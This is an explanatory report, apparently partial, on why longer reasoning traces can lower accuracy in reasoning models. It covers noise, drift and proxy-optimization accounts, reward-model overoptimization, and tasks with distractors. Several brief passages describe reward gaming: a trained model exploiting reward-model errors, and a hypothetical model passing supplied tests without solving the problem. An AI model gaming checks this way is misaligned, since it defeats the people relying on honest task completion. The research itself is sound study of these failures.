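# When longer reasoning makes AI models worse: inverse scaling with test-time compute

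## How reasoning models spend computation before they answer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Researchers usually measure it by counting the tokens in the trace. According to OpenAI, its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a single problem, which users are billed for but do not see.

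On most hard problems in mathematics, programming and science, more reasoning gives better results. But since 2024 researchers have found tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning trace gets longer. They call this inverse scaling, which means that performance declines as some resource grows. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), who set out to find such failures, still begin *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with the observation that more reasoning tokens generally make models more capable. This report examines when and why extra reasoning fails.

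### How traces became long

OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024, but OpenAI did not publish its training method. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes training a model named R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used a template instructing the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. For mathematics, a simple rule compared the final answer with the known solution, and for programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The reward did not depend on the content or length of the reasoning.

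For each question the model wrote 16 complete attempts. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong attempt about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right attempts, including the intermediate steps, somewhat more likely, and the text of the wrong ones somewhat less likely. Habits that tend to precede correct answers, such as checking a result or trying another approach, therefore become more common even though they aren't rewarded directly.

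R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew steadily longer as training went on, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning traces, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written.

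Length and accuracy rose together, but this alone does not show that the added length improved accuracy. Room to reason does seem to have mattered, since both measures jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training. However, *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a failed experiment in which researchers rewarded a small image-and-text model directly for longer responses. The responses grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about level. Long traces seem to be useful when training on correct answers has shaped their content, and much less useful when length is the target.

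DeepSeek also avoided using learned reward models (neural networks that estimate how good an answer is) in this reasoning training. It had observed that during large-scale reinforcement learning, the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors. Checkable answers leave less room for this, but many requests don't have one. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek used learned scores of helpfulness and safety on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on such scores could lead the model to raise its score without improving its answers.

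### One long trace or many separate ones

Lengthening a trace is only one way to spend test-time compute. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, in which later computation depends on earlier computation, from parallel scaling, in which computations run independently. Sequential scaling lengthens one trace. Parallel sampling produces several traces for the same question, then takes a majority vote or selects one by some score. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates test-time scaling from test-time learning because neither form of scaling makes a lasting change to the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), however, uses "sequential" for repeated refinement and "internal scaling" for a model's own adjustment of its trace length.

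A single reasoning trace can build on its earlier results, including mistaken ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with only one trace can recover from an early misconception only by revising its reasoning within that trace. Mistakes in one independent sample don't carry over to the others, but choosing among the samples requires a rule, which can also be wrong.

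Researchers still disagree about whether sequential or parallel scaling improves results more for the same amount of compute. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured sequential scaling, partly because majority voting over as many as 64 answers from their base model performed worse than their reasoning model. But the reasoning model had additional training, so that comparison cannot settle the matter. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compares the two methods more directly, using QwQ and a smaller model distilled from R1. For the same number of tokens, parallel sampling raised coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, much more than repeated self-revision did. Coverage overstates the practical benefit of parallel sampling, though, because a user still has to find the correct attempt.

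Whether sequential or parallel scaling is more efficient depends on the problem and on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or time. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the best mix of revision and parallel sampling changed with the difficulty of the problem, and adjusting the mix to match could beat a standard parallel method with as little as a quarter of the computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that sequential scaling used fewer tokens on a set of mathematics problems, while parallel sampling could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. Most of the evidence on inverse scaling concerns sequential scaling, so the failures it shows may not occur when a model votes among separate traces.

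### How researchers change the length of a trace

The most common method is to ask for more or less reasoning, either by giving the model a budget in tokens or by choosing an effort level. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic used to let developers set a token budget, but deprecated that control on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in favour of effort levels.

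Effort levels give experimenters only loose control over how long a model reasons. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, describes the setting as a behavioural signal and not a strict token budget. The setting affects tool calls and the visible answer as well as the reasoning trace, and its levels are not equivalent across models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, reason for different amounts at the same level. A drop in accuracy between "high" and "max" is therefore direct evidence about the setting but only indirect evidence about the length of the trace. The same page advises developers to start at "high" with Claude Fable 5.2, because most of the gain in capability is already present at that level and gains above it are uneven. Uneven gains are not inverse scaling, but they do mean that Anthropic does not promise steady improvement at higher levels.

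Researchers can control the length of reasoning more forcefully by intervening in the model's output. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model, s1-32B, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then controlled how long it reasoned using a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer. To lengthen it, they suppressed that marker whenever the model produced it and added the word "Wait". In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

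Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems on a 30-problem test. Accuracy leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reanalyzed the rising curve and attributed most, if not all, of it to the traces that the experimenters had cut short. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with accuracy rising at the fourth insertion and falling at the fifth. Such graphs call for caution in general, because it is fairly easy to show that a model does worse when interrupted, and this is little evidence of what happens when a trace runs past its usual end.

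*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used two versions of the technique. One varied the number of inserted "Waits", and the other kept inserting them until the trace reached an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Both give precise control, but they produce text the model would not have written by itself.

The remaining method compares the short and long traces a model produces when the experimenter does not control their length. Comparing traces from different questions would be misleading, because models both write more and fail more on harder questions. Gema and colleagues therefore sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by length, and computed accuracy at each rank across all questions. They call this natural overthinking, and they use the term controlled overthinking when the experimenter varies the requested budget. Ranking within each question holds difficulty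 fixed, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes errors, because an early mistake may itself make a trace longer.

### From larger models to longer traces

The term "inverse scaling" predates reasoning models and first referred to training. Language models learn to predict text, and larger models trained on more data predict it better. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) looked for tasks on which such models did worse. They ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and tested the entries on several model families whose training computation spanned five orders of magnitude. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won a third prize, and none met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize.

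The winning tasks are easy for people. In Memo Trap, models must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder", which they had seen many times in training. In another task, models must choose which one a beagle is *not* a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". Small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones recognized that beagles are dogs but missed the negation.

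McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes: memorized text that overrides the instruction, imitation of human errors, an easier task that resembles the real one, and misleading examples in the prompt. The beagle question illustrates the easier task. A model first becomes good enough to do the easier task reliably, and a still better model may do the real one. If so, the decline should eventually reverse as models improve. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the prize tasks and found that the decline reversed on six of the eleven. When the prompt included intermediate reasoning steps, many of these showed steady improvement instead, so written reasoning first appeared in this research as a remedy for inverse scaling.

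The first complaint about reasoning models was that they wasted computation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models to add 2 and 3. On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first solution was correct and took only 39. Later solutions counted the sum out with objects, checked it by subtraction and converted it into binary and Roman numerals. The pattern also appeared on three sets of mathematics problems, where the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer.

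Chen and colleagues called this overthinking, by which they meant wasted tokens rather than lost accuracy. On the easiest of the three sets, QwQ answered 96.9% of the problems correctly, against 95.6% for a conventional Llama model that used less than a quarter of the tokens. After further training on its own shorter solutions, QwQ wrote 48.6% fewer tokens on a harder set and kept its accuracy. The word still often has this sense, as in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), where it refers to tokens that bring little or no gain. Other researchers now use it for reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

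Gema and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2025, using tasks they built for the purpose. They needed new tasks because performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize problems declined little as reasoning models wrote longer traces. The errors that larger models make, such as answering "fonder", apparently have a different cause from the errors that come with longer traces.

### Why the failures matter to an argument about AI risk

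Part of the concern about advanced AI rests on what may be called the maximization argument. The argument is that any objective people can specify or measure is only a proxy for what they want, so a system that optimizes the proxy harder will at some point produce worse outcomes, and catastrophic ones if it optimizes hard enough. If longer reasoning is a way of optimizing harder, inverse scaling looks like a small example of this problem.

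In one form of parallel sampling, a system draws many answers and returns the one that a learned score ranks highest. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that one is excellent, but also the chance that one scores well because of a flaw in the score. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which adding candidates helps at first and then hurts. But making a single trace longer doesn't involve optimizing an explicit score, so a fall in accuracy there could have other explanations.

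The stronger optimization hypothesis is that extra thinking makes the model better at satisfying some objective, possibly the wrong one. For example, a student who knows that the examiner counts technical terms might use an extra hour to add more of them, which would raise the mark but make the essay worse. The drift hypothesis is that extra thinking carries repeated runs away from the question in the same direction, without better satisfying any objective. The noise hypothesis is that extra thinking scatters the runs in different directions.

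## Three explanations and what each predicts

Noise, drift and stronger optimization could each make accuracy fall as reasoning traces get longer. To tell them apart, we need to know what else each would change, and several simple mathematical models make this fairly precise. These models leave out nearly everything about how a language model produces text, so they can show that a mechanism would be enough to cause a decline, but not that it caused a particular one.

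### Noise: answers scattered around a fixed centre

*Does Thinking More always Help?* models an answer as a point on a line. When a language model answers the same question many times, its answers form a bell curve around some centre. The reward is another bell curve, highest at the best possible answer. Longer reasoning widens the spread of the answers but doesn't move their centre.

Let g be the distance between the two centres, and let s be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. Then:

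expected reward = (2πs)^(−1/2) × exp(−g² / 2s)

As the spread grows, the exponential part of the formula rises because more answers land near the best one. The factor in front of it falls because more answers also land far away. Expected reward peaks at s = g², where the two effects balance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centres are 2 apart and the reward curve has a variance of 1. If every run gives the same answer, the answer variance is 0 and the expected reward is 0.054. The expected reward peaks at 0.121 when the answer variance is 3, and falls to 0.088 when it is 15. If the centres are only 0.5 apart, the expected reward falls throughout, from 0.352 to 0.193 to 0.099 at the same three variances.

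The rise in the first example occurs because some runs now land closer to the right answer by chance, even though the typical answer is as wrong as before. The paper therefore calls the early gains from extra thinking an illusion.

That conclusion depends on what the model leaves out. In it, reasoning never improves an answer, so any gain must come from chance. Most test questions also have distinct right and wrong answers, with no equivalent of a near miss. The link between reasoning length and the spread of answers is a further hypothesis, which the paper supports by measuring how much an AI model's answers vary as the experimenters add "Wait".

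The fixed centre is the most important assumption here, because it excludes drift. Suppose instead that the answers have no spread and that extra thinking moves their centre, first to a distance of 1.54 from the best answer and then back out to 1.74. The expected rewards are again 0.054, 0.121 and 0.088, although every run of a given length now gives the same answer. So a good fit between the noise model and an accuracy curve is not evidence against drift.

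The model also fits poorly with the paper's recommended remedy, a majority vote among separate traces. On the line, the most common answer is the centre. If the centre is 2 away from the best answer, a vote among many runs returns the centre and scores 0.054, less than a single run scores at either of the wider spreads. Voting helps when the centre is close to the best answer, but in that case extra spread produces no initial rise. A test set could include both kinds of question, some producing the rise and others the benefit of voting, but the average curve would then describe neither kind.

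### Errors that build up step by step

Another family of models starts from the steps themselves. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but creates more opportunities for a mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this trade-off into a formula for the best number of steps. Let T be the number of operations in a problem, such as the additions in a long sum, and N the number of steps, so that each step covers T/N operations. M is the largest number of operations the model can do in one step, and C is the largest number it can handle in a whole problem. In the simplest version, and leaving out a constant factor:

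accuracy = [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]^N

The term 1 − T/C is the chance that the model correctly writes down the next part of the problem, and this chance is lower for bigger problems. The term 1 − T/(NM) is the chance that the model solves that part, and it is higher when the parts are smaller. The model has to do both correctly at each of the N steps, so the formula multiplies the two chances and raises the product to the power N.

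For example, with 10 operations (T = 10) and invented values of M = 20 and C = 500, accuracy is 49% with one step, 54% with three, 49% with ten and 40% with twenty. The exact optimum is N = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), where Z is the lower branch of the Lambert function (the inverse of w·eʷ) at −(1 − T/C)/e. Here the optimum is 2.8 steps. Doubling the number of operations raises it to 4.2, and doubling M halves it to 1.4. The best reasoning length is therefore longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models.

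Wu and colleagues tested this on small GPT-2 models that they trained to do sums with 16 to 64 additions. A control token set how many additions the model did per step. Accuracy rose and then fell as steps increased, and the best number of steps was higher for harder sums and lower for models with more layers. On competition algebra problems, the best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 for one with 72 billion. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 results because the Qwen2.5 models chose their own lengths.

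In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can bring a model's reasoning closer to the best length. If so, a well-trained reasoning model should tend to stop at about the right point, and its performance should decline mainly when someone makes it reason longer or gives it a kind of problem it wasn't trained on.

Two other papers derive an optimal length from quite different assumptions. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices among a limited number of options. The error of a single choice grows as a power of the number of options, so dividing one large choice into several smaller ones helps, up to an optimal depth. If each choice has too few options, dividing the problem increases the error. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) derives the optimum from a trade-off between underfitting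 and overfitting. In both, as in the formula above, the best length shrinks as models become more capable, so observing this pattern doesn't tell us which assumptions are right.

In the formula of Wu and colleagues, a single mistake is fatal, so accuracy approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Real traces contain corrections as well as mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, allow for both. They consider a model that answers a question repeatedly, seeing its previous answer each time. Each round spoils a right answer with probability a and repairs a wrong one with probability b. If the first answer is right with probability p, then after i further rounds:

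accuracy = L + (1 − a − b)^i × (p − L), where L = b / (a + b)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each extra step has a 2% chance of making a right answer wrong and a 3% chance of making a wrong answer right. Accuracy then approaches 0.03/(0.02 + 0.03), or 60%, wherever it starts. If the model first answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, its accuracy falls to 78% after ten steps and 62% after fifty. If it starts at 20% on a hard question, its accuracy rises to 36% after ten steps and 57% after fifty.

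The same process would look like inverse scaling on a test of easy questions and ordinary scaling on a test of hard ones. Each step is more likely to fix a given wrong answer than to spoil a given right one, but a model that is usually right has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Accuracy can therefore fall even if longer reasoning doesn't make the model better at pursuing any objective, right or wrong.

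In this model, accuracy on a single question moves steadily toward its limit, but average accuracy can rise and then fall if the probabilities differ between questions. For example, half the questions in a test might start at 20% accuracy, with a repair probability of 0.18 and a spoiling probability of 0.02, while the other half start at 90%, with a repair probability of 0.005 and a spoiling probability of 0.015. Average accuracy rises from 55% to 80% after ten steps because the hard questions improve quickly, then falls to 69% after fifty because the easy ones slowly get worse.

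*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares full reasoning traces with an ideal strategy that stops each trace at the first point where the model would answer correctly. The ideal strategy does better at every amount of computation, so some traces must reach a right answer and then abandon it. But the strategy requires knowing the answer in advance and counts lucky early guesses as correct, so the difference probably overstates how much sound reasoning is lost.

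Wang and colleagues use two states as a deliberate simplification, and each of their steps is a whole round of answering, not a sentence within a trace. Within one long trace, the risk of a mistake may well change. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that it grows, because the model tracks its earlier results less reliably as the text lengthens. They tested models on puzzles that require an exact sequence of rearrangements. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If the risk per move were constant, a 78% success rate at 10 moves would imply 0.78³, or 47%, at 30. A risk that starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per move fits both observed rates.

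This experiment compares puzzles that need more moves with puzzles that need fewer, so it doesn't directly show that more thinking about the same puzzle does harm. Guo and colleagues found that training a model on traces of the best length improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, brought a small model close to 100% accuracy on their sums by training it on solutions of the best length. So choosing the right length may matter a lot for some tasks and very little for others. Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks in which a model must track an exact state, and they expect longer reasoning to still help on tasks such as most school arithmetic problems.

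They also measure what they call state drift, which is how far the positions a model reports in its trace depart from the true ones. A single run can depart in this way under either drift or noise as defined here, so distinguishing the two requires checking whether repeated runs depart in the same direction.

### Drift and noise behind the same accuracy

Drift and noise can reduce accuracy by the same amount at every reasoning length, so telling them apart requires looking at how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model answers a five-option question correctly in 90% of runs with short reasoning and 60% with long reasoning. Under drift, the 40% of long runs that go wrong all choose the same wrong option, while under noise they split evenly among the four wrong options, with 10% of runs choosing each.

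One way to measure the spread is by how often two runs agree. In this example, two long runs agree 52% of the time under drift and 40% under noise. Agreement among the wrong runs alone is a better measure, because it stays high throughout drift. Overall agreement can mislead because it also falls while drift is under way. Two runs agree 82% of the time when 90% of runs are right and the rest share one wrong answer, but only 50% of the time when the runs are evenly split between those two answers.

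Majority voting offers another test. A vote picks the model's more likely answer more often than a single run does, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and its runs are independent. If each run has a 60% chance of being right, a vote among 11 runs is right 75% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 25% of the time.

With more than two options, voting also shows whether the wrong answers cluster on one option or spread across several. Suppose longer reasoning lowers accuracy on the five-option question to 40%. If the wrong runs all choose the same option, as with drift, taking the most common answer from 11 runs lowers accuracy further, to 25%. If they spread evenly over the other four options, as with noise, the same vote raises accuracy to about 71%, with ties broken at random, which recovers most of the lost accuracy.

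When a question has only two possible answers, all the wrong runs give the same answer, so their spread carries no information. Pure noise can lower accuracy to 50%, the rate of random guessing, but no further. If accuracy falls below 50% as reasoning gets longer, something is consistently biasing the runs toward the wrong answer.

These calculations apply to one question at a time, but published scores are usually averages over many questions. If a model answers each two-way question correctly in 60% of runs, voting raises its score to 75%. If it answers the same 60% of questions correctly in every run and fails the rest, its score is also 60%, but voting doesn't change it. Researchers therefore need repeated runs on the same questions to tell drift from noise, but many experiments on reasoning length report only the average.

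Wu and colleagues took majority votes among 20 to 50 solutions by each of two ordinary language models on 100 questions from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 35% with 20 solutions to 38% with 50, and Qwen2.5 7B's stayed at 34%. If the right answer had usually been the most common one, more votes should have helped noticeably. On most of these questions, the models seem either to have picked a wrong option most often or to have picked almost at random.

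Errors this consistent may have nothing to do with the length of reasoning. A better test of drift and noise would compare how much voting helps with short and long reasoning on the same questions. Wu and colleagues come closer to this by grouping the solutions by length and counting votes only from the groups with the most agreement. With 50 solutions, this raised accuracy to 41% for Llama and 40% for Qwen. Those gains amount to three and six questions, respectively, so they could easily be due to chance.

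### Stronger optimization: selecting for a flawed score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a well-measured example of optimizing an imperfect score harder and harder, though it concerns selecting among answers rather than lengthening a trace. Human judgments would have been too expensive at this scale, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences and used them as proxies. For each prompt, a language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n selection.

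They found that the true reward of the selected answer follows a simple law:

true reward = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, and d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers away from the language model's normal one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Answers taken without selection have an average reward of zero.

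With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.25, which corresponds to about 12 candidates. Choosing the better of two answers gives a reward of 0.36, and choosing the best of 12 gives 0.625. The reward then falls to 0.46 with 100 candidates and 0.07 with 1,000. Beyond roughly 1,400 candidates, the answer the proxy ranks highest is worse on average than one drawn at random.

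Gao and colleagues chose this law after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward accurately. The proxy score kept rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d. A rising proxy score with a falling true score is characteristic of stronger optimization, and the noise and drift explanations don't predict this combination.

Under standard assumptions, the true reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual answers. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent random error, selection would favour answers whose errors happened to raise their score, as well as good answers. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues give an example of systematic error, in which a reward model has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones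 are better. Selecting hard for its score produces answers far longer than any it learned from, and at those lengths the relationship no longer holds. They attribute the β term mainly to errors of this kind, and found that β was smaller for larger proxies.

A more capable language model did not over-optimize sooner. When Gao and colleagues replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the true reward peaked at almost the same d. In this experiment, optimizing harder meant choosing from more candidates. The result is a reason not to equate that with being more capable, though they tried only these two sizes.

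Later work questions whether a decline is the general rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that true performance grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence that Gao and colleagues call d² or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. The paper reports that this law fits better than alternative formulas, using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. Under this law, further optimization of a flawed proxy eventually stops improving true performance but does not reduce it.

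None of this obviously applies to a single long trace, which Hariri and colleagues define as one unfinished line of text that further computation extends. A single trace has no n to put into the formula, and therefore no d. A trace that is ten times longer has used ten times as much computation, but nothing about how it is produced guarantees that it scores higher on anything.

The comparison may still hold in part. A model can propose several solutions within one trace and settle on one, as QwQ did when it produced 13 solutions to 2 + 3. That resembles selection, although each solution depends on the ones before it and nobody has specified the rule for choosing. Reinforcement learning is optimization, and it may have taught the model to use its trace to look for answers that a checker would accept. If the checker is flawed, a longer trace could give the model more time to find the flaw.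 For example, a model writing a program might discover that it can pass the supplied tests without solving the problem.

To support this explanation, researchers have to identify the proxy and show that its score rises with the length of reasoning while the intended result gets worse. They have to name the proxy before looking at the results, because almost any consistent error can be described afterwards as success at something. For example, if longer reasoning leads a model to use irrelevant numbers from the question, its behavior could be described as optimizing for using every number provided. That description adds nothing unless something independent, such as the reward used in training, would have pushed the model toward that objective. Without this requirement, drift and stronger optimization would be impossible to tell apart, because repeated runs go wrong in the same way under both.

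### What to measure

Testing clearer instructions or worked examples can provide further evidence. If long reasoning drifts because the model stops focusing on the relevant parts of a question, an example showing which information to use should correct the drift and remove much of the decline. If the cause is noise, the same example might improve accuracy at every length, but there is little reason to expect it to stop answers from varying more as reasoning gets longer.

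Under stronger optimization, the effect of clearer instructions depends on where the flawed objective came from. They should help if the model is following an ambiguous instruction too literally, but may have little effect if it acquired the objective in training. An improvement would therefore be evidence against noise but would fit both drift and a misunderstood instruction, which makes this the least decisive of the four tests in the table. All four concern what changes as reasoning gets longer on the same questions.

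| What to measure | Noise | Drift | Stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs | Wrong runs give different answers | Wrong runs give the same answer | Wrong runs exploit the same flaw, though their wording may differ |
| Score on a proxy named in advance | No steady rise | No steady rise | Rises while the true result levels off or gets worse |
| Majority vote among 11 runs | Helps while the right answer is still the most common: 60% becomes 75% on a two-way question | Makes things worse once most runs share the error: 40% becomes 25% on a two-way question | Same as drift, and selecting by the proxy score does further harm |
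| Clearer instructions or examples | May raise accuracy at every length, but the decline remains | Much of the decline disappears | Help if the flawed objective came from the prompt, and little if it came from training |

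## Tasks built to make longer reasoning fail

On most standard test questions, extra reasoning improves a model's answers or makes no difference, so researchers studying the failures have had to search for tasks that cause them. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology experiments where people do worse when they think in words.

### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

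Liu and colleagues adapted six such experiments for AI models. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers after chain-of-thought prompting, meaning instructions to reason step by step before answering.

One experiment used artificial grammars, which are small sets of rules for generating strings of letters. The model saw 15 strings from one grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. The researchers made half of the new strings break the rules by replacing a single letter. People can often judge such strings correctly without being able to state the rules, and some studies, though not all, find that they do worse when they try to put the rules into words.

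Across 4,400 of these problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed. The largest gap, on a subset of 440 problems, was between the reasoning model o1-preview, which scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o answering directly, which scored 94.0%. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the models, so GPT-4o's 23-point fall is better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

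It is unclear from these scores whether reasoning misled the models consistently or only made their answers more random. Each question has only two possible answers, and no model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues also tried prompts that guided the models toward ways of reasoning suited to statistical patterns. Accuracy improved but stayed well below that of direct answers.

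Reasoning hurt performance in two of the other experiments. All six image-and-text models that Liu and colleagues tested were worse at recognizing a face among similar ones when they reasoned. Models learning labels that mostly followed a simple rule, with some exceptions, needed up to 331% more rounds of practice when they reasoned.

The remaining three experiments gave mixed results. People who explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true become less likely to notice the inconsistency, but reasoning generally helped models on this task, perhaps because their training data contains a lot of formal logic. Reasoning also helped models choose between options with many features, where people may fail because they can't remember everything. Human failures therefore seem to be a useful guide to where reasoning hurts models when they come from the limits of language, but not when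 they come from limits of human memory or training.

*Mind Your Step* relies on a classic finding that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognize, but the size of this effect seems to depend on when people describe the face. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), when 31 laboratories repeated the experiment and had people describe the face immediately after the video, the description lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 in the original experiments. With the original timing, the effect was close to its original size.

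The test also determines whether the change in a model's answers counts as a failure. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result by examining whether reasoning has a similar effect on tests of implicit bias, which may also measure statistical patterns a model has learned. If reasoning makes a model rely less on such patterns, the model will do worse on the grammar test but appear less biased on the bias test.

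### Nine models and two ways of varying length

Liu and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with no reasoning, which leaves open what happens as a trace gets longer. Gema and colleagues tested this in a July 2025 paper, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They used three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three models with downloadable weights (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1). Besides the tasks below, they asked the models about being shut down, which raises separate questions about safety.

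In the controlled design, the researchers prompted most models with a budget of up to 16,384 tokens and a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told them to use all of their tokens. For the OpenAI models, they chose low, medium or high effort. Each model answered every question three times per setting. Larger budgets lengthened the reasoning traces only modestly. In the natural design, the prompt mentioned no budget, and the researchers compared the shortest to the longest of five responses to each question.

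The researchers called a trend inverse if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. They called it noisy if accuracy changed by more than 2% but the intervals overlapped, and flat if the change was smaller. This rule filters out many chance results, but it puts a drop of 3 points in the same category as a drop of 40.

### Counting two objects

In the simplest task, the model has to count items, and the answer is always 2. One prompt begins "You have a board game and a video game". It then includes a 13% probability that the games came from abroad and a 61% probability for a claim about who gave them as presents. It also includes a friend's opinion that the total is very unlikely to exceed 38 and is probably even. The prompt ends with an instruction to calculate how many games there are.

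Claude Opus 4 answered 2 with reasoning turned off and 26 with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens. In its reasoning trace, the model reached the right answer more than once but kept returning to the percentages, because such precise numbers might be relevant. It finally multiplied 13 by 2, which gives an even number below 38.

Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 such questions, each with one to five pieces of misleading text, called distractors. In the controlled design, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning traces got longer, and the other two Claude models also became less accurate. o3-mini and o3 kept nearly perfect accuracy, while Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved.

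In the natural design, seven of the nine models became less accurate as their responses got longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell most steeply. With five distractors, it was about 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest, although it had shown no clear decline in the controlled design. The researchers ran a compressed version of R1, so the full model might behave somewhat differently. They also note that o3 may have stayed stable partly because its reasoning traces were short on this task.

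Another version replaced the mathematical distractors with snippets of Python code. With longer reasoning in the controlled design, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about 80%. The OpenAI models improved but remained less accurate than Opus 4 was after its decline.

The Claude models' accuracy also declined on the mathematical version when the prompt said they need not use the whole budget, so the instruction to use every token isn't enough to explain these failures. Irrelevant text isn't enough either. Gema and colleagues tried distractors about cognitive biases, philosophy and the behavior of language models, one of which mentioned a wrong total of 4. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every length, dropping by at most about 2 percentage points.

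Accuracy seems to decline only when the distractors look like material for a calculation. This fits drift better than noise, because the subject of the distractors should not matter so much if longer reasoning only scatters a model's answers. Still, different runs could build different calculations from the same material and reach different wrong numbers. A majority vote across runs would help settle this, but Gema and colleagues report only average accuracy.

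They also read the reasoning traces and found that the models tried to use all the information in the prompt. This could be an effect of stronger optimization if training rewarded answers that use every number, as solutions to textbook problems often do, but the counting experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes

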